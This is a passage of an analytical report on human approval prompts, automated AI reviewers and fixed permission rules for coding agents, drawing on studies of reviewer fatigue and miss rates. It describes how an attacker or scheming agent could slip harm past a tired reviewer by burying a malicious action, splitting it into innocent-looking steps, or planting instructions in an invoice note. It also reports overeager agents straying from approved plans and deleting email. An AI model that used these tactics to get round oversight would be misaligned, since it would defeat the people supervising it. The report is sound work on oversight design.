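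### People who stopped 60% of oversteps

In Yan's experiment, people without a software background supervised an agent through 18 everyday actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed every action blocked 59.6% of these, more than four times the rate among Anthropic's testers.

Yan's participants had several advantages. They answered 18 prompts instead of dozens, and each prompt described the action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. Oversteps were also common, so anyone who noticed one had reason to look for more, whereas Anthropic's study included only one dangerous command.

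The type of action made a large difference too. Of the 34 people who reviewed everything, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Only 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Excluding the airport call, the group blocked 68% of the oversteps. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user might welcome a phone call she didn't request. Such differences of opinion are less likely to explain the testers' low score on Anthropic's dangerous commands.

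The two studies suggest that a person stops roughly 14% to 60% of harmful actions. The share is probably near the bottom of that range for a programmer deep in a long coding session, and nearer the top for someone who gets a few readable questions about her own money or messages.

### Do high approval rates prove that nobody is reading?

Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, up from 93% in an earlier article, and takes this as a sign that many people approve by reflex. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this. If one prompt in 500 concerned a harmful command, a reviewer who refused every harmful command and no others would approve 99.8%. Users refuse 3% of prompts, 15 times as many as that reviewer would, though they may not be refusing the harmful ones.

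A more informative comparison is with plans for whole tasks, which Claude Code users reject 39% of the time. They may reject a plan because they dislike the design rather than because they see danger in it, so the figure does not measure safety. But it shows that the same population will read and push back when asked about something they care about. Users also see a plan only once per task, before they have answered a long series of other requests.

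Other studies support the idea that frequent approval requests wear people down. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they gave up reviewing permission details because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites earlier research in which people paid less attention to a warning each time it reappeared. Wang and colleagues compare approval prompts to browser warnings about insecure websites, which users click through more than 90% of the time. They found approval prompts in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined, so the weakness is widespread.

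Reviewers may not notice that their attention has slipped. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers completed short tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a bug without any visible sign of failure. They found and fixed 28 of 71 bugs (39%). In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the required tests, but the extra checks produced evidence that could have exposed the bug in only 35. In five of those 35, the programmer saw the evidence and did not realize what it meant. So more effort at the approval step helps only if the reviewer knows what to look for.

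A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden bugs that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the pattern holds, it would make approval prompts less effective, because a reviewer usually sees a dangerous command after a long run of safe ones.

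### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026, because experiments with planted commands cannot show how much damage users actually suffer. It used sessions that its safety system had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data, and a model graded the harm in each from 0 to 10. A score of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a production database. Harm of at least that level that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

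This comparison is weaker than it looks, because flagged sessions are not a random sample. Suppose manual approval and automated review each covered 10,000 sessions, and each group had ten serious incidents. If the safety system flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automated ones, including all the sessions with incidents, the incident rates among flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two methods were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would have to publish the rate of serious incidents across all sessions of each kind, flagged or not.

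Users also choose which method to use, and their reasons for choosing it affect the result. A programmer might use automated review for most of her work but switch to manual approval for production systems, as Anthropic recommends for high-stakes changes. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more of the work in which a serious accident is possible, so they could have more accidents even if manual approval were just as safe. The figures are consistent with the claim that automated review is safer than approving actions out of habit, but they cannot establish how much safer.

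Neither study compares approval prompts with having no check at all. Stopping 13.6% of dangerous commands is much worse than stopping 89%, but better than stopping none.

### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers' attention runs out, asking them to approve every action may protect less than asking selectively. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates this. An automated filter scores each proposed action for risk, sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer, and allows the rest. A dangerous action can get through because the filter allowed it or because a tired reviewer approved it.

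The reviewer's reliability r is the probability of stopping a dangerous action, and it depends on ℓ, the number of requests reviewed so far:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

C is the reviewer's capacity, the number of requests a person can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches every danger in the first 25 requests. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 50% at the 50th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

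Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, 83 of which carried a label meaning that they needed approval or should never run. These are the results for a capacity of 25:

| Policy | Share of actions sent to the reviewer | Share of dangerous actions that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Safest threshold | 64% | 42% |
| Ask about everything | 100% | 57% |

In the simulation, requesting approval for 36% fewer actions prevents more harm because most of the actions the filter removes are safe, so the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones before getting tired.

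The result depends on how well the filter distinguishes dangerous actions from harmless ones. In Turan's formula, even an exhausted reviewer catches one dangerous action in five, so every extra request adds some protection. If the filter chose at random which actions to leave out, asking about everything would be the safest policy. Reducing the number of prompts therefore helps only if the firm removes those for harmless actions.

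The same formula shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue. Suppose an attacker hides one malicious action behind 50 routine ones. If the filter sends 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the reviewer has answered 44 requests before the malicious one arrives and, with a capacity of 25, has roughly a 40% chance of approving it. If the filter sends only 26%, the reviewer has answered about 13 and is still at full attention.

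All of this is a simulation, as Turan acknowledges. No people took part, and the shape of the fatigue curve is assumed. One author labelled the actions, and the three AI-simulated reviewers agreed only moderately about which were risky. Anthropic's testers lend some support to the decline in reliability, but not to its assumed levels. Their reliability was about 17% at the start of their sessions, below the minimum the formula allows.

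Yan's results also suggest that fewer prompts don't always produce more careful answers. Participants who first set standing rules saw fewer prompts but approved 66.8% of the oversteps that reached them, compared with 40.3% for those who reviewed everything. Eighteen prompts may be too few for fatigue to matter, and people who had just written rules may have felt that they had already taken precautions.

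### What about catastrophe?

The harms in these studies are mostly deleted files, leaked credentials and damaged databases. The highest level on Anthropic's severity scale is irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. None of the studies measures how well approval prompts would stop agents deliberately working against their users, or actions that harm many organisations at once.

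Rare events are hard to measure even with a lot of data. If a provider observed 100,000 sessions without a catastrophe, it could conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance was below about 3 in 100,000 per session. At a million sessions a day, that could still mean up to about 30 catastrophes a day. Past sessions are also weak evidence about a new model that behaves differently.

Reviewers will probably do worse against deliberate harm. A capable agent with its own aims could put the harmful part in a script with an ordinary name, wait until the reviewer had approved fifty harmless requests, or divide the work into steps that each look innocent. In Turan's example, an agent reads a secret, writes it to a file and then publishes the file. A person who judges each request separately may approve all three.

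On one reading of this evidence, weak gates are dangerous because they give false assurance. A firm that believes a person is checking every action may grant its agents permissions that it would otherwise withhold. Let q be the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and let g be the proportion by which the firm's misplaced confidence increases the number of harmful attempts. Harm with the gate, relative to harm without it, is then

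(1 + g) × (1 − q)

The gate does more harm than good if this exceeds 1, which happens when g > q ÷ (1 − q). For q = 13.6%, the threshold is about 16%. A firm that gives its agents enough extra access to raise harmful attempts by more than that would have been safer with tighter permissions and no approval prompts. For q = 60%, attempts would have to rise by more than 150%. The programmers in Dissanayake's study were highly confident when they had missed a bug, which makes it plausible that firms would grant too much access, though nobody has measured how approval prompts change the permissions that firms grant.

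On the other reading, even a small chance of stopping an irreversible act can justify the prompts. Sixty prompts a day take the invoicing firm's programmer 15 minutes, which costs $3,750 over 250 working days at $60 an hour. Suppose one particular agent action would cost the firm $1 million, and she has a 13.6% chance of stopping it. The prompts are then worth their cost if the chance that an agent attempts the action in a given year exceeds about 2.8%. Five prompts a day would cost about $310 a year. If they included the disastrous action and she caught it 17% of the time, a yearly chance of 0.2% would be enough. For harms that no firm could compensate, such as deaths, the required chance would be smaller still.

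The second argument is strongest when prompts are few, the action is irreversible, and the firm sets permissions on the assumption that the reviewer might miss a harmful action. The first argument better fits long streams of routine prompts, which take more time and prevent less harm but still look like supervision. Anthropic's engineers made a similar distinction when they introduced automated review. They recommended it to people who had been skipping permission checks altogether, but wrote that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

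## Can gates cost less without protecting less?

One reply to the objection is that it applies only to clumsy approval requirements, such as a prompt before every command. This is largely right about the burden on users, since newer designs remove most prompts. Some of these designs also stop more harmful actions than constant prompting does. But each design leaves something unchecked, and users who save time on approvals may leave their agents running unsupervised for longer.

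### Asking only about actions that are hard to undo

The simplest improvement is to stop requiring approval for harmless actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system whose agents help scientists run computing jobs. By default, an agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before it submits a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine commands. It must also ask before it writes anywhere else in the user's home directory, because an agent that could change its own configuration file might loosen its own permissions.

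*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. Software then blocks the worst actions, allows the low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person.

A rough calculation shows where to draw the line. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, H the loss if it is, q the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops, and c the cost of asking. A prompt is worthwhile if

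p × q × H > c

Fifteen seconds of a programmer's time cost 25 cents, and Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands. At those rates, if a mistake would cost $10 to repair, a prompt is worthwhile only if the chance of harm exceeds about 18%. If the action could cost the firm $1 million, a chance of one in 540,000 is enough to justify a prompt. So even with an inattentive reviewer, the invoicing firm should require approval for writes to the production database but not for most edits to code.

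Asking for approval only on some actions can save users a lot of time. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a snapshot of 10,000 actions by coding agents at work inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have prompted the user. At 15 seconds a prompt, answering them would take three hours, compared with nearly 42 if every action needed approval. Wang and colleagues single out a research system called RTBAS, which asks only when it estimates that the risk is high. It prevented every targeted attack in its tests and lost 2% of its usefulness on ordinary tasks.

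All of this depends on sorting the actions correctly, because nobody sees a dangerous action that the software has classed as safe. It also matters whether anyone will notice a mistake in time to undo it. With automated review on, Claude Code can edit project files unchecked. Anthropic justifies this by saying that people can review the edits later through version control, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by looking only at the results. For example, a firm could reverse a wrong tax rate in a code file in a minute, but might send out wrong invoices for months before anyone notices it.

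### Approving a plan or a source once

A person can also approve more than one action at a time. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing a ten-item to-do list. Their software labels the email untrusted because it comes from outside, and once the agent has read it, each of the ten tasks needs its own approval. Their agent, PRUDENTIA, can instead ask the user to endorse the email. If she does, the software relabels it as trusted, and the agent carries out all ten tasks without asking again. On tasks where the agent had to act on what it read, PRUDENTIA needed as little as 40% as many approvals as FIDES, a comparable agent.

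The drawback is that one decision now covers ten actions. If someone has slipped a malicious item into the list, ten separate prompts would let the user refuse that item alone. With an endorsement, she has to spot it while reading the email. She may well read one email more carefully than ten prompts, but the experiments don't show whether she would, because Kolluri and colleagues assumed that people would review every request correctly. They kept separate approvals for releasing private data, since whether a document should be shared depends on who will receive it.

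Users do seem to read plans, since they reject 39% of those Claude Code proposes, but approving a plan doesn't make the agent follow it. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorted users' reports of failures in delegated work. In 11.5% of the reported failures, the agent departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. Only 1.8% concerned a bad plan, though this share may be low because users rejected many bad plans before they could do harm. Both figures are shares of complaints, so they don't show how often agents stray from plans in general.

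Plan approval therefore protects more if software checks each action against the plan and prompts the user again when the two differ. The programmer at the invoicing firm would approve a plan to edit two files and run the tests. If the agent then tried to write to the production database, which the plan did not mention, she would get another prompt.

### Showing what an action would do

Sorting actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed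 to send email, and the file name looks ordinary, so an approval prompt would give her no reason to refuse.

The researchers designed a prompt that displays the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action awaiting approval, and the action's consequence. The consequence shown is that an attachment built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor. The prompt does not label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare it with the restriction.

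Eighty unpaid volunteers, recruited through social media, tested the design. Each used one of four kinds of prompt and judged six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
| Description and exact details of the action | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
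| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it around the consequence may also have helped, but this is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues estimated that this reduced harmful approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, after adjusting for differences in task and reviewer, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The new display didn't help when the violation depended on a chain of earlier steps. Volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with either version.

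The consequence display took about 17 seconds longer than the short description and stopped an additional 31% of harmful requests. Seventeen seconds cost the invoicing firm 28 cents, so the longer prompt is worthwhile if the expected loss from an action, p × H, is more than about 90 cents. The write to the tax table would meet that threshold, but nearly all of the programmer's 60 daily prompts would not. The calculation ignores refusals of harmless requests, which rose from 10 to 17. Both error rates would probably differ in real work, because half of the requests in this study were harmful and the volunteers had reason to be suspicious. Claude Code users, by comparison, refuse only 3% of prompts.

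The display also needs monitoring software that records where the contents of each file came from. In a separate test without human reviewers, this monitor detected 107 of 120 violations, reported too little evidence to decide on six, and missed seven. A reviewer would have had no warning about the seven it missed. When some of the records were missing, it detected only 64% of the violations that had built up over several steps. The monitor can also block actions by itself. In tests with two small open-weight models, automatic blocking reduced the malicious runs that ended in harm from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one model and from 58 to 7 out of 120 for the other. Each agent completed four fewer of its 120 harmless tasks.

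### Fixed rules in software

Some requirements are precise enough for ordinary code to check every time, without a person or AI model. For instance, an airline's agent should not cancel a flight the customer has already taken, and a few lines of code in the cancellation tool can make that impossible. Hong, She and colleagues (2026) call such checks symbolic guardrails in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They tested agents on three sets of tasks, first with the rules only in the agent's written instructions and then with software that enforced them.

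| Agent's job and model | Tasks with a violation, no enforcement | Task success, no enforcement | Task success, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline customer service, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car voice assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

Enforcement removed all of these violations, and task success went up in every row. Only the gains for the voice assistant and the medical agent were statistically significant. When the medical agent was compared with a version that had more general tools, its gain shrank to three points and was not significant. Still, none of these results suggest that the rules made the agents less useful. Hong and colleagues think the error messages helped because they showed an agent why a forbidden action had failed, so it could try another way instead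 of finishing the task wrongly.

This looks inconsistent with the losses of up to 30% that researchers found for defences that label data as trusted or untrusted. The results probably differ because the two kinds of rule block different actions. A correct run never needs to cancel a flight that has already taken place, but many correct runs involve acting on a stranger's email, which the label-based defences block unless a person approves.

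Fixed rules work best for agents with a narrow job. Hong and colleagues judged that software could enforce 74% of the requirements they examined, and that 95% of those needed only simple checks. Much of the rest needed common sense, such as deciding whether a customer had explicitly asked for compensation. They had to generate the medical requirements with AI models, so the 74% figure may not hold for the requirements a hospital would want.

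The share is far lower for a general coding agent. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in their instruction files for Claude Code, and estimated that the product's built-in permission controls could enforce 16.6% of them. That estimate is too high, because the software that produced it often counted a rule as enforceable for mentioning a command or a file. When people checked a sample, only about 35% of those matches were right, which would put the true share near 6%. A permission setting can block a file by name, but it can't detect a password inside another file, so it can't enforce a rule against ever saving secrets in the code.

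The invoicing firm could get around this by replacing the agent's general database access with a tool that changes one tax rate at a time and accepts only rates from the official list. The agent could then fix the bug without an approval prompt but could not delete the table. Someone would have to build that tool, though, and the next bug might need a different one.

### Automated review

Automated review can handle cases that nobody has written a rule for. According to figures Anthropic published in March 2026, its reviewer for Claude Code wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that overeager agents had attempted in real sessions. With so few dangerous actions in the sample, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

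These two errors trade off because any reviewer is unsure about some actions. If it blocks those actions, it stops more dangerous ones but also more harmless ones. The results from each of the two stages in Anthropic's system show this tradeoff.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Filter followed by second check | 0.4% | 17% |

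The first filter has instructions to block when in doubt. The second check looks only at what the filter flagged, so it can release those actions but cannot catch dangerous ones the filter missed. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. The second check then prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through about one more dangerous action. A firm might accept that for test files but not for customers' records.

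Cursor therefore tells its reviewing model to be more lenient when the stakes are low and more cautious when they are high. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, whereas some of Cursor's enterprise customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked. Many of the model's blocks never reach the user, because the agent finds another way, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. The 4% can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.4%, since it includes actions that the model was right to block. The figures show that the design is convenient, but they don't show how well it protects, because Gomes and McPeak give no miss rate.

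OpenAI's reviewer saves even more time. Of the 10,000 actions in the snapshot by Trębacz and colleagues, 720 left the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7. The agent found a safer route in four of the denied cases, so only three of the 10,000 actions ended with a question to the user. In tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overeager behaviour.

Developers can sometimes improve a reviewer by giving it more information. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Anthropic's reviewer with synthetic attacks. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic didn't publish how often the reviewer blocked harmless actions before and after the change, so part of the improvement may have come from blocking more actions overall.

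How much a reviewer adds also depends on how well the agent resists attacks without one. Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with no gate and 5.83% of the time with OpenAI's automated review, a reduction of about 70%. Attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with no gate and never with Anthropic's review.

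### Objections to automated review

An AI reviewer may share the agent's blind spots, especially if the same company trained both on similar data. If the agent mistakes a live database for a test copy, the reviewer may too. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security or protect against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do. They recommend using other kinds of monitoring alongside it.

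The developers reply, in part, that the two models have different jobs. The agent is under pressure to finish its task, while the reviewer only has to decide whether an action should run. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that they can't persuade it to approve a bad action. This doesn't help when both models lack the same information. A fixed rule, such as a read-only connection, prevents the damage even if neither model has been told that the database is live. Adding a person who answers every prompt would probably help little, as Anthropic's study of testers suggested.

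Critics can also object that a model's approval is not human consent. The programmer has the authority to decide what happens to her firm's tax table, and she can answer for the decision afterwards. A model can only estimate what she would have decided. In most of the misses that Anthropic's engineers examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but mistook a loosely worded request for permission. The engineers tried to correct this by changing the reviewer's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

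A defender of automated review can answer that clicking "allow" by reflex is barely consent either. Firms can also make some decisions in advance. Anthropic lets them list actions that the automated reviewer must never approve, even if an employee asks for them. A manager writing such a list has time to think, unlike an employee facing a fiftieth prompt, but can list only the dangers she foresees.

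The most serious objection is that cheaper gates invite longer unattended runs, so that total harm may rise even as each action becomes safer. Anthropic presents longer runs as a benefit of automated review. Total harm depends on the number of actions, the share that are harmful and the share of those that the gate misses. If a new gate misses a smaller share, total harm still rises once

(actions with new gate ÷ actions with old gate) > (share missed by old gate ÷ share missed by new gate)

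Anthropic's testers missed 86.4% of dangerous commands. If automated review misses 17%, a firm that used it to replace reviewers like these could run about five times as many actions before total harm increased. The people who reviewed every action in Yan's experiment missed 40.4%, so a firm replacing reviewers like them could run only about 2.4 times as many. Both estimates are rough because the people and the AI reviewer judged different actions.

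The 25% increase in pull requests that Anthropic reports is well below either limit. But if the programmer used to supervise one agent for eight hours a day and now leaves four running around the clock, the firm goes from 8 agent-hours a day to 96, twelve times as many. Each accident might also do more damage, because nobody is there to interrupt the agent. Summer Yue was there to interrupt hers when it began deleting her email.

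Twelve times as many agent-hours should also produce more finished work, so harm per task could still fall. Harm per task is a reasonable measure for small, repairable accidents, but less so for a disaster the firm could not survive, where the total chance over the year matters. Longer runs don't have to give an agent wider access. According to OpenAI's Codex documentation, automated review changes who approves a request but leaves the agent's sandbox, network and file limits unchanged.

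Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes by hand, which would limit the danger where it is greatest, but only if they remember to do it. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by November 2026 interactive sessions on every plan started in automated review. The invoicing firm could avoid relying on memory by making the agent's database connection read-only and sending each proposed write to a person, with its consequences shown. Five such requests a day, at 33 seconds each, would take less than three minutes. A request at 1 a.m. would still wait until morning, but the agent could continue any work that didn't depend on the answer.

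## Do users turn gates off or move to less careful providers?

Users who are tired of approval prompts can turn them off in products such as Claude Code instead of changing providers, and many have done so. There is far less evidence that prompts drive people to less careful providers. The cases that critics cite began with a refusal, a ban or a price change.

### Turning the prompts off

The best figures on how often users bypass permission checks come from Anthropic, which published them in August 2026 to support its move to automated review. By June, 62% of Claude Code users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command (a text instruction to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

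The 62% overstates how many people have given up on prompts, because it includes anyone who clicked "don't ask again" even once. A programmer who does that for the command that runs her tests loses very little protection. The 25% is more worrying. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands when prompts were on. If other reviewers do the same, and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, then leaving a quarter of sessions unchecked lowers the share stopped to about 10% overall.

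Standing rules weaken the prompts further. Among people who use Claude Code from the command line, 49.5% had written at least one rule that lets shell commands run without a prompt. Some rules are narrow, but Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% allow any command that starts a programming language such as Python. A rule that allows Python lets the agent run any program it writes in Python, including one that deletes or uploads files. In effect, nearly half of command-line users had allowed everything if the 5% and 43% refer to all of them, or about a quarter if they refer only to users who had written rules. The share of users with hand-written rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

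Anthropic says that Gusto, a small-business software company, adopted automated review because constant prompts were pushing its engineers to skip permission checks entirely. This is a vendor's account of a satisfied customer, but it directly links the prompts to the skipped checks. Since mid-May, about 10% of Gusto's sessions have included at least one blocked action. Automated review also ignores standing rules broad enough to let any code run, although those rules apply again if the user switches to another mode. A gate that interrupts people less can therefore check more of the agent's work, because people leave it on.

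### Do experienced users stop supervising?

Anthropic found in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy that Claude Code users rely more on full auto-approval as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one stretch of work before the agent stops.

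Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each action in advance to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible because someone who approves every action can redirect the agent at the next approval prompt and has little reason to interrupt it.

The rise in interruptions is weak evidence of closer attention, though. The Decoder, a technology news site, observed that experienced users don't intervene much more often than beginners, and about 91% of their turns still run without an interruption. Experienced users may also set the agent longer tasks, which would give them more time in each turn to interrupt. If their turns lasted 1.8 times as long, that alone could explain the rise from 5% to 9%. Some of the trend may also come from who stays, since people who reach 750 sessions probably liked working with an agent from the start.

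People also interrupt agents mostly to steer the work rather than to prevent harm. Anthropic used its model to sort 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was to prevent harm, though some corrections may have prevented it.

An interruption also comes after the agent has started. That is soon enough if the agent is halfway through rewriting a file, but too late if it has just run a command that empties a database table.

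Anthropic's own staff show a different trend from its customers. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per staff session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled. Better agents probably need less correction, so we can't judge how carefully people are watching from a change in interventions alone.

On Anthropic's public API, the service other companies use to build on its models, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Anthropic cannot see reviews inside its customers' systems, so both figures may be too low. The company suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

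Experienced users still supervise their agents, but many have given up the only check that happens before an agent acts. Watching the agent is enough for the invoicing firm's code edits, which the programmer can reverse, but it would not protect the tax table.

### Unapproved AI tools at work

Employees can also get around restrictions by using tools their employer has not approved. Gartner, a research and advisory company, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders between March and May 2025. In 69% of their organisations, someone suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Santana Gomes (2026) uses this figure to support a version of the displacement claim, arguing that restricting access to AI without offering a supervised alternative moves activity to places where hardly anyone can monitor it.

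The survey makes it likely that unapproved use is widespread, but it doesn't measure how much there is. ITPro reported that organisations counted even if they only suspected it, so a company of 10,000 people with one suspected offender would count as much as a company where everyone ignored the rules. The survey also asked leaders about banned tools, and an employee who gets around a ban may still be willing to answer an approval prompt.

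A newer Gartner survey suggests that giving people an approved AI tool may not keep them from using others. Gartner surveyed 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. According to Dynamic Business, 88% of employees who had AI tools from their company also used personal ones for work. Lack of access therefore cannot fully explain why they used personal tools. Habit, a better model or fewer restrictions could all have played a part.

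People can switch to a personal tool without moving to a less careful provider. If the invoicing firm's programmer pastes code into her own Claude account, the provider and its safeguards stay the same, but she loses her employer's protections, such as its logs and its limits on which data an agent may read. For a firm that relies on those limits, the loss could matter more than a change of provider.

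### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

Hugging Face moved its break-in analysis to GLM-5.2 because of a refusal rather than an approval prompt. In their July 2026 Reuters report on the case, Soni and Singh wrote that Anthropic's Fable 5 passes cybersecurity requests to an older model and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol has protections that block such work.

Hugging Face was also unusually well prepared to leave, with the hardware and staff to run a large open model during an emergency. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has built his business around open models and has opposed policies that would restrict them (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Delangue told Forlini that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". The invoicing firm would want the same freedom during a break-in, but it might have nobody who could set up such a model in time.

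The episode concerned one task, and OpenAI later let Hugging Face join a programme that gives vetted defenders wider access. It also cannot explain the general popularity of GLM-5.2, which was already growing quickly before the break-in in July. In the two weeks after the model became available on 16 June, its daily volume on the AI Gateway, a service that passes requests to many models, grew about fiftyfold, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). Soni and Singh report that the model was gaining users in Silicon Valley because it nearly matched OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in coding and agent work at a lower cost.

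### Nearly three weeks without Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to keep foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

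The withdrawal gave customers a good reason to consider open-weight models, since neither a government nor a company can take back a model that people have already downloaded. Haitham Mengad, co-founder of a music startup, told AFP that losing Fable 5 was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative (eNCA, *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*). Four days after the order, Gordon (2026) predicted in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the withdrawal might give such models a big boost. Palazzolo, in *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown*, reported that developers felt burned after building on models that then disappeared, but she also named rising costs as a reason open models were benefitting.

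Customers who left are harder to find. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), all its other models remained available, so the easiest replacement for Fable 5 was another Claude model. Most of Anthropic's customers on the AI Gateway probably did not yet depend on Fable 5, because in the four days before its withdrawal it received 22 requests for every 100 that went to the older Opus 4.8.

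Anthropic's share of spending on the AI Gateway was 61% in June, down from 65% in May but about the same as in April. Some of that drop may reflect customers moving to other providers, but there was no lasting exodus. Ramp, a corporate spending company, found that the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.1 percentage points in July, to 43.5%. Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reported that this was the largest gain of any provider that month. However, a firm that kept its Claude subscription and added an open model as a backup would still count as paying Anthropic, so Ramp's figure doesn't show how such a firm divided its work between the two.

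GLM-5.2 came out four days after the order, at roughly a fifth of the price of Opus 4.8. A firm that started using it in late June might have wanted a cheaper model, a model that nobody could withdraw, or both. The usage figures don't show which, and neither motive involves approval prompts.

### OpenClaw users lose their flat rate

In April 2026, Anthropic stopped customers from using flat-rate Claude subscriptions to power outside agents such as OpenClaw. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* reports that customers could still run OpenClaw on Claude but had to pay for what they used. An agent that works around the clock uses far more computing than a person in a chat window, and a $20 monthly subscription had covered both. Some users responded by looking into models they could run on their own computers.

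Hugging Face had already published a guide for these users, *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), dated 27 March. It explained how to move their agents to an open model, either on a hosted service or on a computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. Hugging Face said this would usually cost a fraction as much. The guide also promoted the company's own hosting service, and it gives no figure for how many people followed the instructions.

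People who did follow them changed the model and kept the scaffold, so any approval settings they had made in OpenClaw could have stayed unchanged. But those who moved to a local model gave up the monitoring a hosted provider can do, so a price change can reduce safety even when no gate is involved.

Anthropic later allowed outside agents on subscriptions again, but only up to a separate monthly credit. Many replies to the announcement were angry, and some people wrote that they were switching to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*), though the posts don't show how many did. OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months at the time. Codex has its own sandbox and automated review, so these users were not moving to an agent without oversight.

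### The fall from 55% to 33% on OpenRouter

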